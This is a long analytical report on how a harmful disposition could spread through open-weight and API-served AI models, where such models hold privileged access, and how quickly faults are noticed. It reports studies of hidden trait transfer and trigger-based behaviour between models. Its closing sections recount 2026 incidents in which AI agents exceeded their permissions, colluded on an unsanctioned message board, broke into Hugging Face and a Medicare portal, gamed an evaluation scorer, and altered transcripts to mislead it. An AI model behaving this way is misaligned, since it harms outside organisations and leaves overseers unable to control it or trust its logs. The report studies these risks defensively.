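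This difference probably matters in practice, because a developer that distils its own large model into a smaller one has all the probabilities, whereas a rival that imitates an API model mostly has only the text of its replies. Text can carry more than numbers, though. Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences crossed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering.

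Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is within a lineage. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it rose and then fell as the LoRA add-on got larger, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training and in 12.9% without a system prompt, against a baseline of 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of their smallest Pythia model, so Nief and Fu's title seems too strong. But the dependence on the system prompt would limit the harm, since customers write their own.

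Liking owls is a simple trait, and a dangerous disposition might be more complex. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students with the same base model, trained on the teacher's probabilities over number sequences, answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, compared with 95.5% for the teacher. Three students trained in the same way ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. The students never answered in French when the prompt had a man's name or no name. Students also learned the rule from the numbers alone, without the probabilities, but this took 50 times as much data and the rate peaked at 17.0%.

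Dubiński and colleagues also got a Qwen model to cheat in a chess game it could win only by hacking the software. Student models trained on number sequences it generated tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This behavior is closer to what a misaligned agent might do with its permissions. In another test, a student with the same base model as its teacher improved at counting letters, from 27.3% to 59.8%. Nvidia's Nemotron did not gain the skill, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

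The experiments support a weaker form of the original condition. A trait passes readily between models that share a base, although usually at reduced strength. It passes only faintly between models with different bases, unless the student has access to the teacher's probabilities. All the results come from laboratory experiments, and Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much such transfer matters in commercial training.

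### Weaknesses that cross lineages

Models from different lineages could still fail together if they shared weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this in a pool of models. The score is the smallest number of attacks that together compromise a given share of the pool, divided by the number of models. If one attack works on all of eight models, the score is 1/8. If each model needs its own attack, the score is 1. A low score means that the models share weaknesses. The true minimum is too hard to compute, so the researchers estimate it with a search that may use more attacks than necessary.

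They applied the measure to language models before and after fine-tuning on reasoning written by a common teacher. Here "compromised" means that a model complied with a harmful request, and the scores are averages over 100 such requests. A model that complied without any attack counted as compromised already. The teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and then, on top of it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These are the scores for compromising every model in the pool:

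| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models: five Qwen, one Llama | 0.543 | 0.512 | 0.288 |
| Eight models from five developers | 0.676 | 0.509 | 0.478 |

The average number of attacks needed fell from about 3.3 to 1.7 in the six-model pool and from 5.4 to 3.8 in the eight-model pool. These scores come from Opus 4.6, the version named in the abstract. The introduction mentions Opus 4.5, which seems to belong to a separate set of eight community-made models in the appendix.

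Part of the fall could come from fine-tuning itself, which often weakens a model's safeguards whichever teacher is used, so that fewer attacks are needed to compromise it. In a pool of ten small models, the systemic score for compromising 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%, so individual weakening does not seem to explain the whole fall. But each pool was compared only with its own earlier state, and a pool whose members had each learned from a different teacher would have been a better control. The measure also concerns deliberate attacks, and a model can be vulnerable to these without having any harmful disposition of its own.

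Ross, So and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion that appears to point the other way in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models from four companies the same 64 trading scenarios, subtracted the part of each model's trades that responded to mispricing, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models were, the more strongly their remainders were correlated. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. As in the variance formula for correlated failures, this correlation limits how much averaging can help. Averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010, about half that of a single model.

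At most three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, which is far too few to show that providers don't matter and that buying from two companies would therefore give little protection. More importantly, two models from one company can have quite different weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about copies of a single model.

Ross and colleagues give better evidence that one input can mislead unrelated models. In a simulated market, they gave every agent commentary claiming the asset was worth less than its true value. Two Claude models and one Gemini model always traded in the right direction under neutral commentary, but did so only 42%, 54% and 68% of the time under the false commentary. Prices then strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders alone.

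They also cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched one time in three. Kim and colleagues attributed the agreement partly to shared architectures, so the evidence on whether common origins matter is mixed. However, both studies measure mistakes. Models trained on similar text may well give the same wrong answer to a misleading question, but that does not mean they would all start deleting backups on the same date.

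### Variety among API models

API providers commonly sell several sizes of model at once and keep older dated versions available for customers who need stable behaviour, so one provider's customers don't all use the same model. The models' names don't reliably show which ones are related. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano did not. A customer who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to escape a fault in the starting model might therefore have gained little.

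Customers can also change how often a disposition appears in an API model through their system prompts. The instruction to format answers as Python did this with GPT-4o. Some providers also offer fine-tuning through the API, which produces a private version for one customer. The experiments on emergent misalignment used this service, so a customer can create a new fault in an API model as easily as in an open-weight one. Neither prompts nor fine-tuning removes a disposition from the provider's own weights, and customers who only write prompts use those weights unchanged.

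### How far one disposition could reach

A model's deployment base is every place where people use it or a model derived from it. How much of that base one disposition could reach depends on where the disposition starts.

| Where it starts | Plausible reach | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of an open-weight model | Most of that model's lineage | Measured through clean post-training and some fine-tuning; inferred for quantised and merged copies |
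| One organisation's fine-tuned version | That version and anything built on it | Inferred |
| One version of an API model | Every customer on that version, at rates that vary with their prompts | Follows from the shared weights; effect of prompts measured on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| An API model whose outputs help to train its successors | Versions with the same starting weights; others less surely | Measured for simple preferences; inferred for commercial products |
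| A teacher that several developers imitate | Several lineages, but weakly | Measured for simple preferences; inferred for harmful dispositions |

"Most of that model's lineage" is a judgement, because nobody has surveyed how many copies in use are exact, quantised or fine-tuned. For example, if half the copies were exact or only quantised, and all of those and half of the rest kept the disposition, three-quarters of the lineage would have it. That would still be only part of open-weight use, since models from different developers mostly have different bases.

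A flaw in one version of an API model affects nearly everyone using that version, but it is uncertain how far the flaw extends to the provider's other versions. Outsiders can seldom tell, because providers rarely publish which of their models share starting weights or were trained on one another's outputs. Two API customers on different versions may be using closely related models without knowing it, whereas users of open weights can often look up the base model theirs came from.

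## Which kind of model holds more privileged access today?

How far a bad disposition reaches depends on how many privileged footholds run on the models that have it. Nobody publishes a count of footholds by model. Analysts instead count products, downloads, money, exposed servers and tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write, not access credentials). These measures give different answers about whether open-weight or API-served models are ahead, mostly because they count different things.

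### Concentration by lineage and by operator

Use is concentrated by lineage when most of it runs on a few base models and their descendants, and by operator when a few organisations run most of the copies. Lineage determines how many deployments with privileged access could share a fault, and the number of operators determines how many parties would have to act to remove it. A developer that serves its own closed model is the operator for every customer, so API use is concentrated in both ways. Open-weight use can be concentrated in a few lineages but spread across thousands of operators, though one hosting company can also run an open-weight model for a great many customers.

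Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single supplier gives H = 1, and ten equal suppliers give H = 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal suppliers that would be just as concentrated. H is also the chance that two randomly chosen units of use come from the same supplier, and so roughly the chance that both would be exposed to a fault in that supplier's model.

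*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) applied the index to Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Concentration among models, developers and countries fell for several years as hobbyists and volunteer groups joined in, then rose again in 2025 with the success of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The data cover every kind of model, including image generators, so they are limited evidence about agents in particular.

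### Products, tokens and money

The best evidence on commercial agents is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran agents on their own models. Nearly all the others relied mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, although nine of the 30 let the user choose between providers. Every agent on the list could be a foothold, because the index included only products that had write access to a computer and could choose their own tools.

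But the index counts a product with a million users the same as one with a thousand. It also leaves out tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, and everything companies build for internal use, which is where open weights are most likely to be used. Open-weight use has also grown very quickly since the list closed.

Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that software developers use to send requests to many different models. Open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. They accounted for only 14% of spending, while Anthropic alone received 64%. Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* reports a similar split from a study by the consulting firm Capgemini. On OpenRouter, another gateway, open-weight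 models accounted for 72% of traffic and 27% of spending in September.

Price explains most of the gap. Vercel's figures imply that open-weight tokens cost about 87% less than closed ones, and Capgemini also found them 87% cheaper on average. Counting tokens therefore gives more weight to cheap models that do bulk work, while counting spending gives more weight to expensive ones. Neither measures what a model was allowed to access.

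Gateways also attract customers who want to switch between models. A company that buys only Claude has little reason to use one, and OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) excludes usage on a provider's own API. Data from both gateways therefore probably overstate the share of open-weight models in the whole market.

Databricks, which sells data and AI software to large companies, has an index that may reflect corporate use more closely. The index is based on anonymised data from more than 10,000 organisations that use the company's Unity Gateway, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens there rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. This is a vendor's count of its own customers, but because the share quadrupled in four months, any verdict on the present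 balance is provisional.

Many American businesses depend on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so a fault in either lineage would expose many companies. In September 2026, according to Big Technology, 55.9% of the businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid for AI, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. The last two figures add up to 84.4%, so at least 28.5% of the tracked businesses paid both, which is about half of those that paid for any AI.

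Menlo Ventures' survey is the most detailed and the least trustworthy. The venture-capital firm commissioned a poll of 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026, and 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports the results in Chinese. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of enterprise AI spending, up from 50% a year earlier, while open models received 19%, up from 11%. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) appears under a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock-market listing "from your partners", so the firm has a stake in the results.

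The 19% is also hard to reconcile with the survey's other numbers. Open models reportedly processed 2,900 trillion tokens a month at about $0.13 per million, or roughly $4.5 billion a year, but 19% of the reported $177 billion total would be about $34 billion. The share must include something besides paid tokens, such as hardware, or refer to a smaller total.

### Downloads, families and the index

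The usual measure for open-weight models is downloads from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 language models by March 2026. Qwen had 942.1 million and Meta's Llama had 476.0 million. Qwen's lead was larger in new derivatives (fine-tuned versions and add-ons), where its share in February 2026 was 69% against Meta's 11%.

Alibaba claims more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face counted about half as many Qwen derivatives, 151,448, in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. Google's models had the next most, at 82,506.

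Download counts are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand explain that automated software tests download small models repeatedly, while a company may download a large model once and run it for a year on thousands of machines. About three-quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Qwen leads among these small models, but DeepSeek has 47% of downloads among models with at least 250 billion parameters. In Menlo's survey, Qwen gets 3% of American companies' spending on open models, while Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gets 61%. Since companies are more likely to give difficult work with wide permissions to large models, Qwen's lead in downloads is probably weak evidence of privileged access.

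The table gives the Herfindahl index for the shares these sources publish. Where they leave part of the total unassigned, the lower figure is the index if many tiny suppliers split the remainder, and the higher figure is the index if one supplier holds all of it.

| What is counted | Largest share | H | Equal suppliers with the same H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of open language models to March 2026, by family (Lambert and Brand) | Qwen, 46% | 0.28–0.31 | 3 to 4 |
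| New derivatives in February 2026, by family (Lambert and Brand) | Qwen, 69% | 0.49–0.53 | 2 |
| Downloads of the ten most popular open models above 250 billion parameters, by family (Lambert and Brand) | DeepSeek, 60% | 0.42 | 2 to 3 |
| US companies' spending on open models, by family (Menlo survey) | Kimi, 61% | 0.41 | 2 to 3 |
| Spending on closed models through Vercel, August 2026, by developer | Anthropic, 74% | 0.55–0.62 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
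| Tokens for OpenRouter's ten most-used models, open and closed, to 15 September 2026, by developer | DeepSeek, 28% | 0.20 | 5 |

The Vercel figure, for example, is based on the 86% of spending that went to closed models. Anthropic's 64% of all spending is 74% of that, and 0.74² is 0.55. The remaining 26% would add 0.07 if it all went to one other developer. The two rows for whole models include only the ten most popular, so a full count would probably give lower figures.

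By these numbers, use is slightly less concentrated among open-weight models than among closed ones. Two or three families account for most of the use of each kind. OpenRouter looks more varied because its ranking mixes the two kinds and counts tokens, and no developer dominates by that measure.

The index overstates concentration by lineage because a family is a brand that may contain many lineages. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, and developers generally train different sizes from different starting weights, so a bad disposition in a small Qwen model may be absent from a large one. The same problem applies to closed families. Claude Opus 5 took 22.5% of all spending through Vercel in August. If it shared nothing with other Claude versions, the largest lineage on Vercel would have 22.5% of spending, not Anthropic's 64%.

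The closed models in the Vercel row are only somewhat less concentrated by operator than by developer, because cloud companies also serve them. No source gives an equivalent figure for hosted open weights, but the available evidence suggests that outside hosts matter. Menlo's survey found that only 10% of AI developers trained open models further on their own data, and that 91% of those relied on an outside partner. Cursor, the coding company whose agent deleted PocketOS's database, has built on a Chinese open model and uses the hosting company Fireworks to run it during training. If a handful of such hosts run most open-weight agents, those agents have far fewer operators than the downloads suggest.

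### A census of exposed servers

Privately held copies of open-weight models are much harder to count. The largest attempt is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 with Censys, a company that scans the internet. It looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on your own computer. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Many owners had changed it, deliberately or by accident.

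Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once. About 23,000 (13%) appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76% of the observations. *The silent substrate*, a Computer Weekly article by one of the researchers, reports that these persistent hosts stayed online for four to five months on average.

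The hosts were widely scattered. In one classification by network type, consumer and telecom networks had the largest share, 56%. In another, large cloud companies and home or telecom networks each had 32%. Among hosts running a model when scanned, small independent cloud providers had the largest share. The researchers could not identify the network type of 16% to 19% of the hosts.

The models were much less varied. Llama ranked first, Qwen2 second and Google's Gemma2 third by observations, hosts and days online. Most hosts kept several models, and the pairing of Llama and Qwen2 alone appeared on 40,694 of them. The 4-bit quantisation format Q4_K_M appeared on 48% of hosts, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of all formats observed. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which fits on a good gaming computer.

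SentinelLABS calls this pattern a "governance inversion". Thousands of households and small businesses are responsible for the running copies, but nearly all of them depend on a few laboratories' decisions about which models to release. The usual assumption is the reverse, that a few accountable companies deploy a technology that many suppliers contribute to. The laboratories can influence what future hosts will run but have no authority over present ones. The owners have that authority, but few could judge whether their model has a fault. This also makes the hosts difficult to patch.

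If each host had its own operator, and observations measured use, the 13% of hosts that are persistent would account for 76% of use and the rest for 24%. The Herfindahl index by operator would then be about 0.00003, the same as for 39,000 equal operators. Even if one owner ran 1,000 of the persistent hosts, the index would be only about 0.001. SentinelLABS does not publish the families' shares as percentages, so the index by lineage is unknown, but since three families lead by every measure, it must be thousands of times higher than 0.00003.

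Two unrelated models in Q4_K_M still have different weights, so their shared format is only weak evidence that they are alike. A flaw in the software that reads the format could affect both, as SentinelLABS warns, but a behavioral tendency in one would not appear in the other.

### How many of these hosts are footholds?

The census total is a poor estimate of how many exposed hosts exist at once. A host seen for one afternoon counts as much as one that ran throughout the census, and if the scanners identified hosts by internet address, a home computer whose address changed could count several times. The researchers made 7.23 million observations in 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. Seeing a host takes at least one observation, so they saw at most about 24,700 hosts on an average day.

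An independent count supports this scale. In *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure*, CyberDesserts (2026) compared the search engines Shodan and Censys on 11 May 2026 and found roughly 25,000 to 30,000 exposed Ollama deployments. The counts agree only roughly because their methods and dates differ, but 175,108 is clearly a total accumulated over months.

In another respect the census is far too small, because it counted only machines that their owners had opened to the internet. It missed companies that run open-weight models properly, behind a firewall, and all isolated networks. The researcher writing in Computer Weekly therefore calls 175,000 "a floor, not a ceiling", which is surely right for private use of open weights as a whole. But the uncounted machines may be quite unlike the exposed ones, because a competent IT department is less likely to leave a model open to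 strangers and more likely to run a large one.

This also limits what we can learn from the list of popular models. Llama led the census, yet Lambert and Brand found that its share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, though their data cover only each month's top ten models. People who pay per request switch quickly to newer models, but those who have installed a model may keep using it. A fault in an old Llama model could remain on home computers long after most companies had stopped using the model.

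The most alarming result is that more than 48% of hosts advertised tool-calling, which SentinelLABS takes to mean that the systems can run code and reach other software. The evidence is a list of capabilities that each host returns on request. The list also includes vision, on 22% of hosts, and step-by-step reasoning, on 26%, which are properties of a model. Tool-calling is very probably also a property of the model, meaning that it can produce a request to use a tool. The list does not show whether anyone has connected a tool.

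The software around a model runs the tools, so a stranger who asks an exposed Ollama server for a tool call gets back only text, which nothing on the server has to act on. The danger arises when the owner has also connected an agent that uses the server and has permissions on other systems. About 12,000 exposed hosts are tool-capable on an average day. The number with such an agent is probably much lower, though nobody has measured it.

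CyberDesserts set up a decoy that looked like exposed AI servers and watched the traffic for 72 hours. Attackers overwhelmingly tried to steal passwords, cloud keys and configuration files, and none of the attempts was a targeted attack on the models. This is indirect evidence from one decoy over three days, but it is what one would expect if attackers found ordinary credentials more useful than the tools of an unknown model.

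### Where the permissions are

The evidence on permissions is much better for agents that run on closed models. Staufer and colleagues found that eight of 13 enterprise platforms could update customer records, and that four command-line agents could edit files and run commands. Twenty of the 30 agents they studied supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting a model to outside tools, including 12 of the 13 enterprise agents, according to the AI Agent Index website.

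Once deployed, agents on six of the enterprise platforms can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and run without human involvement. HubSpot's Breeze, which supports only OpenAI models, requires approval by default when a user sets up an action, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

Protections are patchy. Staufer and colleagues found that three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations, and that nine of the 30 agents had some form of documented sandboxing, which isolates an agent from other systems. Another nine had no documented guardrails. Four autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them. These findings come from public documents, so products may have controls that their makers don't describe. But the findings show that agents on GPT, Claude and Gemini have access to company systems in ordinary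 commercial use.

The same software can run on open-weight models, however. Coding agents and general assistants make up almost all of OpenRouter's list of the apps that use it most. Hermes Agent, in first place, runs continuously and has more than 40 built-in tools. Others edit files and run terminal commands. A developer can usually change the model behind such an agent without changing the agent's permissions.

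According to Menlo's report, agents now produce 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. If that is right and open-weight models handle 72% of the traffic, agents running on open-weight models must account for at least 52% of it. Such agents are therefore common among OpenRouter's users, but how many work inside important organisations is unknown. A hobbyist's assistant with full control of a laptop would add many tokens without having access to an important organisation's systems.

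Large companies are moving the same way. AT&T used models from Anthropic and OpenAI for customer service, call transcription and coding. According to The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*, open models made up 20% of AT&T's AI use in May 2026 and 40% a few months later. Those figures don't separate call transcription, which requires hardly any permissions, from coding, where an agent may be able to change the company's software. Half of the executives in Capgemini's study said they would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the cost, which suggests that cheap open models take over the simple work first.

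Confidentiality, by contrast, favors open-weight models. Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the data-centre operator Digital Realty never lets customer data into closed external models and has built an internal chat interface on open weights instead. A company with that policy lets its open-weight model read its most sensitive data, though a chat interface can't necessarily change anything.

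There is little evidence that isolated networks and industrial sites mostly use open-weight models, although a machine without an internet connection can't call a remote API. The best-documented model on classified American networks, Anthropic's Claude, has closed weights. The six cyber agencies' guidance does not identify the models that agents in critical infrastructure and defence run on. No published count separates open-weight from closed-weight models installed on site.

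### A verdict by kind of access

The amount of privileged work each kind of model does depends on its share of tokens and the proportion of those tokens that privileged agents use. Let t be the open-weight share of tokens, b the proportion of open-weight tokens that privileged agents use, and a the same proportion for closed models. Open-weight models do more privileged work if tb > (1 − t)a, or equivalently if b/a > (1 − t)/t.

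| Source of the token share | Open-weight share t | Open weights lead if b/a is above |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks, July 2026 | 7.3% | 12.7 |
| Databricks, November 2026 | 30.9% | 2.2 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 0.8 |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | 72% | 0.4 |

If open-weight tokens were as likely as closed ones to come from a privileged agent, b/a would be 1. Closed models would then lead among Databricks' customers, and open-weight models would lead on Vercel and OpenRouter. The higher price of closed models and companies' stated preference for them in complex work suggest a ratio below 1. But a coding agent can do a lot with little text, so the calculation helps identify what matters but doesn't estimate the number of footholds.

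Databricks' customers are probably more similar than OpenRouter's to the organisations whose failure would matter most, and both gateways' figures exclude purchases directly from the providers. API-served models therefore probably hold more privileged access overall, though the balance and the strength of the evidence vary by kind of access.

| Kind of access | Which probably holds more | Strength of the evidence |
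|---|---|---|
| Write access to company code | API-served models, by a shrinking margin | Moderate: agent products and spending point the same way, but coding agents can switch models |
| Business records and automated office work | API-served models | Moderate: most enterprise platforms in the index use GPT, Claude or Gemini |
| Cloud administration | API-served models | Weak: inferred from coding agents, which often have cloud credentials |
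| Identity systems, device management and security tools | Unknown, perhaps API-served models | Very weak: no usage figures |
| Reading confidential data that may not leave the company | Open weights | Weak: a plausible motive and one named company |
| Isolated, government and industrial networks | Unknown | Very weak: the clearest case involves closed weights installed on site |

The most useful missing figure is the number of agents with write or administrative rights, broken down by model and by who runs the model. Companies such as Databricks and Vercel could supply part of it, because their gateways carry the requests, including descriptions of the available tools. They could count how often each model calls a tool to change a file, a database or an account. OpenRouter already publishes tool use by model, but those counts don't distinguish a web search from the deletion of a server.

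If such a count showed that most agents with write access in large organisations use open-weight models, the first three rows would change. It would then matter a great deal whether a few hosts or thousands of separate companies ran those agents. No gateway could supply the figure for isolated and industrial networks, because their traffic never leaves the site. Only the owners of those networks, or a regulator with access to them, could do the count.

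## How soon would anyone notice that a widely used model had gone wrong?

Nobody can repair or withdraw a faulty model until somebody notices the fault. An API provider is well placed to notice because all its customers' requests go through servers it chose, but in 2026 two leading providers were slow to notice what their own agents were doing. Nobody can see all the requests made to an open-weight model, though anyone can examine the model itself.

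### What a provider can see

An agent's software sends every result back to the model in a request, so a provider that stores these requests has something close to a transcript of the agent's work.

A provider that hosts its model can also compare activity across customers. In February 2026, OpenAI described a cluster of ChatGPT accounts running a dating scam that probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month (Sophia 2026, Reuters). Other accounts posed as law firms to target people who had already lost money to fraud. A single victim could hardly have connected these accounts. But these were people misusing a working model, and a scam is easier to recognise than an agent doing something its owner didn't want.

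A hypothetical example shows how much an API provider's wider view helps. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000, and 1,000 companies each give it 1,000 tasks a month. Each company has about a 10% chance of encountering a case in a given month. The provider has about 100 cases among a million tasks, enough to establish a pattern within days. If the companies instead ran their own open-weight copies, about 95 of them would encounter a case that month, and most would probably treat it as an isolated accident.

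The provider still has to find those 100 cases. If an automatic monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal tasks, it raises about 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them takes a person about 180 hours. For a billion tasks it would take 180,000 hours, so a large provider would have to use another model for most of the checking.

Privacy protections further limit what a provider can see. AiNews describes how OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor its own staff's coding agents, but even that system reveals problems only in narrowly defined ways, to protect the privacy of the sessions. Customers can demand more privacy, and some business contracts forbid the provider to store requests at all. The provider may see nothing on an isolated network, as Anthropic says of its models in classified use. Organisations with the most sensitive systems are also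 the most likely to insist on such terms, so a provider may be least able to monitor its models where they have the most sensitive access.

Requests also don't show what the owner wanted. The call that deleted PocketOS's database was valid, and a company might well have a good reason to delete a storage volume. If a date triggers the disposition, the provider has no evidence of it until the model fails for many customers at once.

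### Detection delays in 2026

The best-documented delays in noticing come from incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents, mostly during testing, got into other organisations' systems. These incidents show how slow even a central operator can be to notice a problem, but they are not evidence of how agents behave for customers, who use different prompts and safeguards.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Days from start to knowledge | Who told whom |
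|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July at the latest | Up to about 120 | Anthropic told the public on 30 July |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | By June | Unclear | Unclear | Outside researchers told the public on 4 September |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time (18 June UTC) | 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September |
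| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 9 | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July |

The Hugging Face case is the best documented. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents wrote their first note to one another on 12 May, during a training run. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

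On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, another alarm led to an investigation and repairs. OpenAI says the leaders who handled it did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The monitoring produced alarms, but the people assessing them misjudged the situation, having never seen agents behave like this.

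The victim, Hugging Face, noticed sooner, detecting the intrusion in the week that began on 13 July, at most five days after the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system in which language models sort security alerts and look for connections between them. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the attack went undetected for longer because it ran over a weekend.

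OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity inside the company, but staff did not at first connect it to the break-in at Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

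OpenAI now claims that its current monitoring, which uses a model to read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Before the attack, such monitoring focused on internal coding, not research workloads. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors on this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so a test on the same incident is weak evidence of how well they would catch the next unfamiliar fault. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying.

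Customers would probably have seen this behaviour less often. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production software and system prompt cut the tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym tasks to less than 1% of the original rate. A second model that reviews risky actions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Both results favour OpenAI's products and come from OpenAI itself. They also fit the finding that the Python instruction could drastically change GPT-4o's behaviour, so a customer with an unusual prompt may have less protection than the average suggests.

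### The agents' message board

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

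An agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on the board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Most were looking for ways to cheat on the evaluation, and they divided the work among themselves. During its active periods, one agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments. By the afternoon of 11 July, nearly all the agents then using the board were attacking Hugging Face, and METR estimates that about 60% of the messages at that stage concerned the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

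The agents also affected one another's aims. According to OpenAI, some stopped working on their own tasks and looked for access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Their messages left a written record of about 14,000 items a day on average. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July, or more than 160 an hour. Copies that misbehaved without contacting one another would leave no such messages, and might produce only a few odd actions at each company.

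METR found that, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had altered small parts to make it look as if they had run a different command. They did this because they thought the scorer would read the transcripts. A provider that judges an agent's behaviour by the agent's own log could be misled in the same way.

The investigation was limited. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the New York Times, complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had set the terms and allowed data on only one week. METR's account partly supports this. OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts that METR read dated from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were out of scope. But METR also says that OpenAI twice invited its researchers back and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. The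 researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". Outside access to a provider's records therefore depends on the provider's consent, and even when the provider agrees, there is too much to read.

### Breaches that nobody noticed at the time

The victim of a breach may not notice it, as happened with a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then got into a statistics service that Services Australia runs for Medicare. OpenAI says it has no evidence that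 the agent saw patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August, during a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard a week after that. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September.

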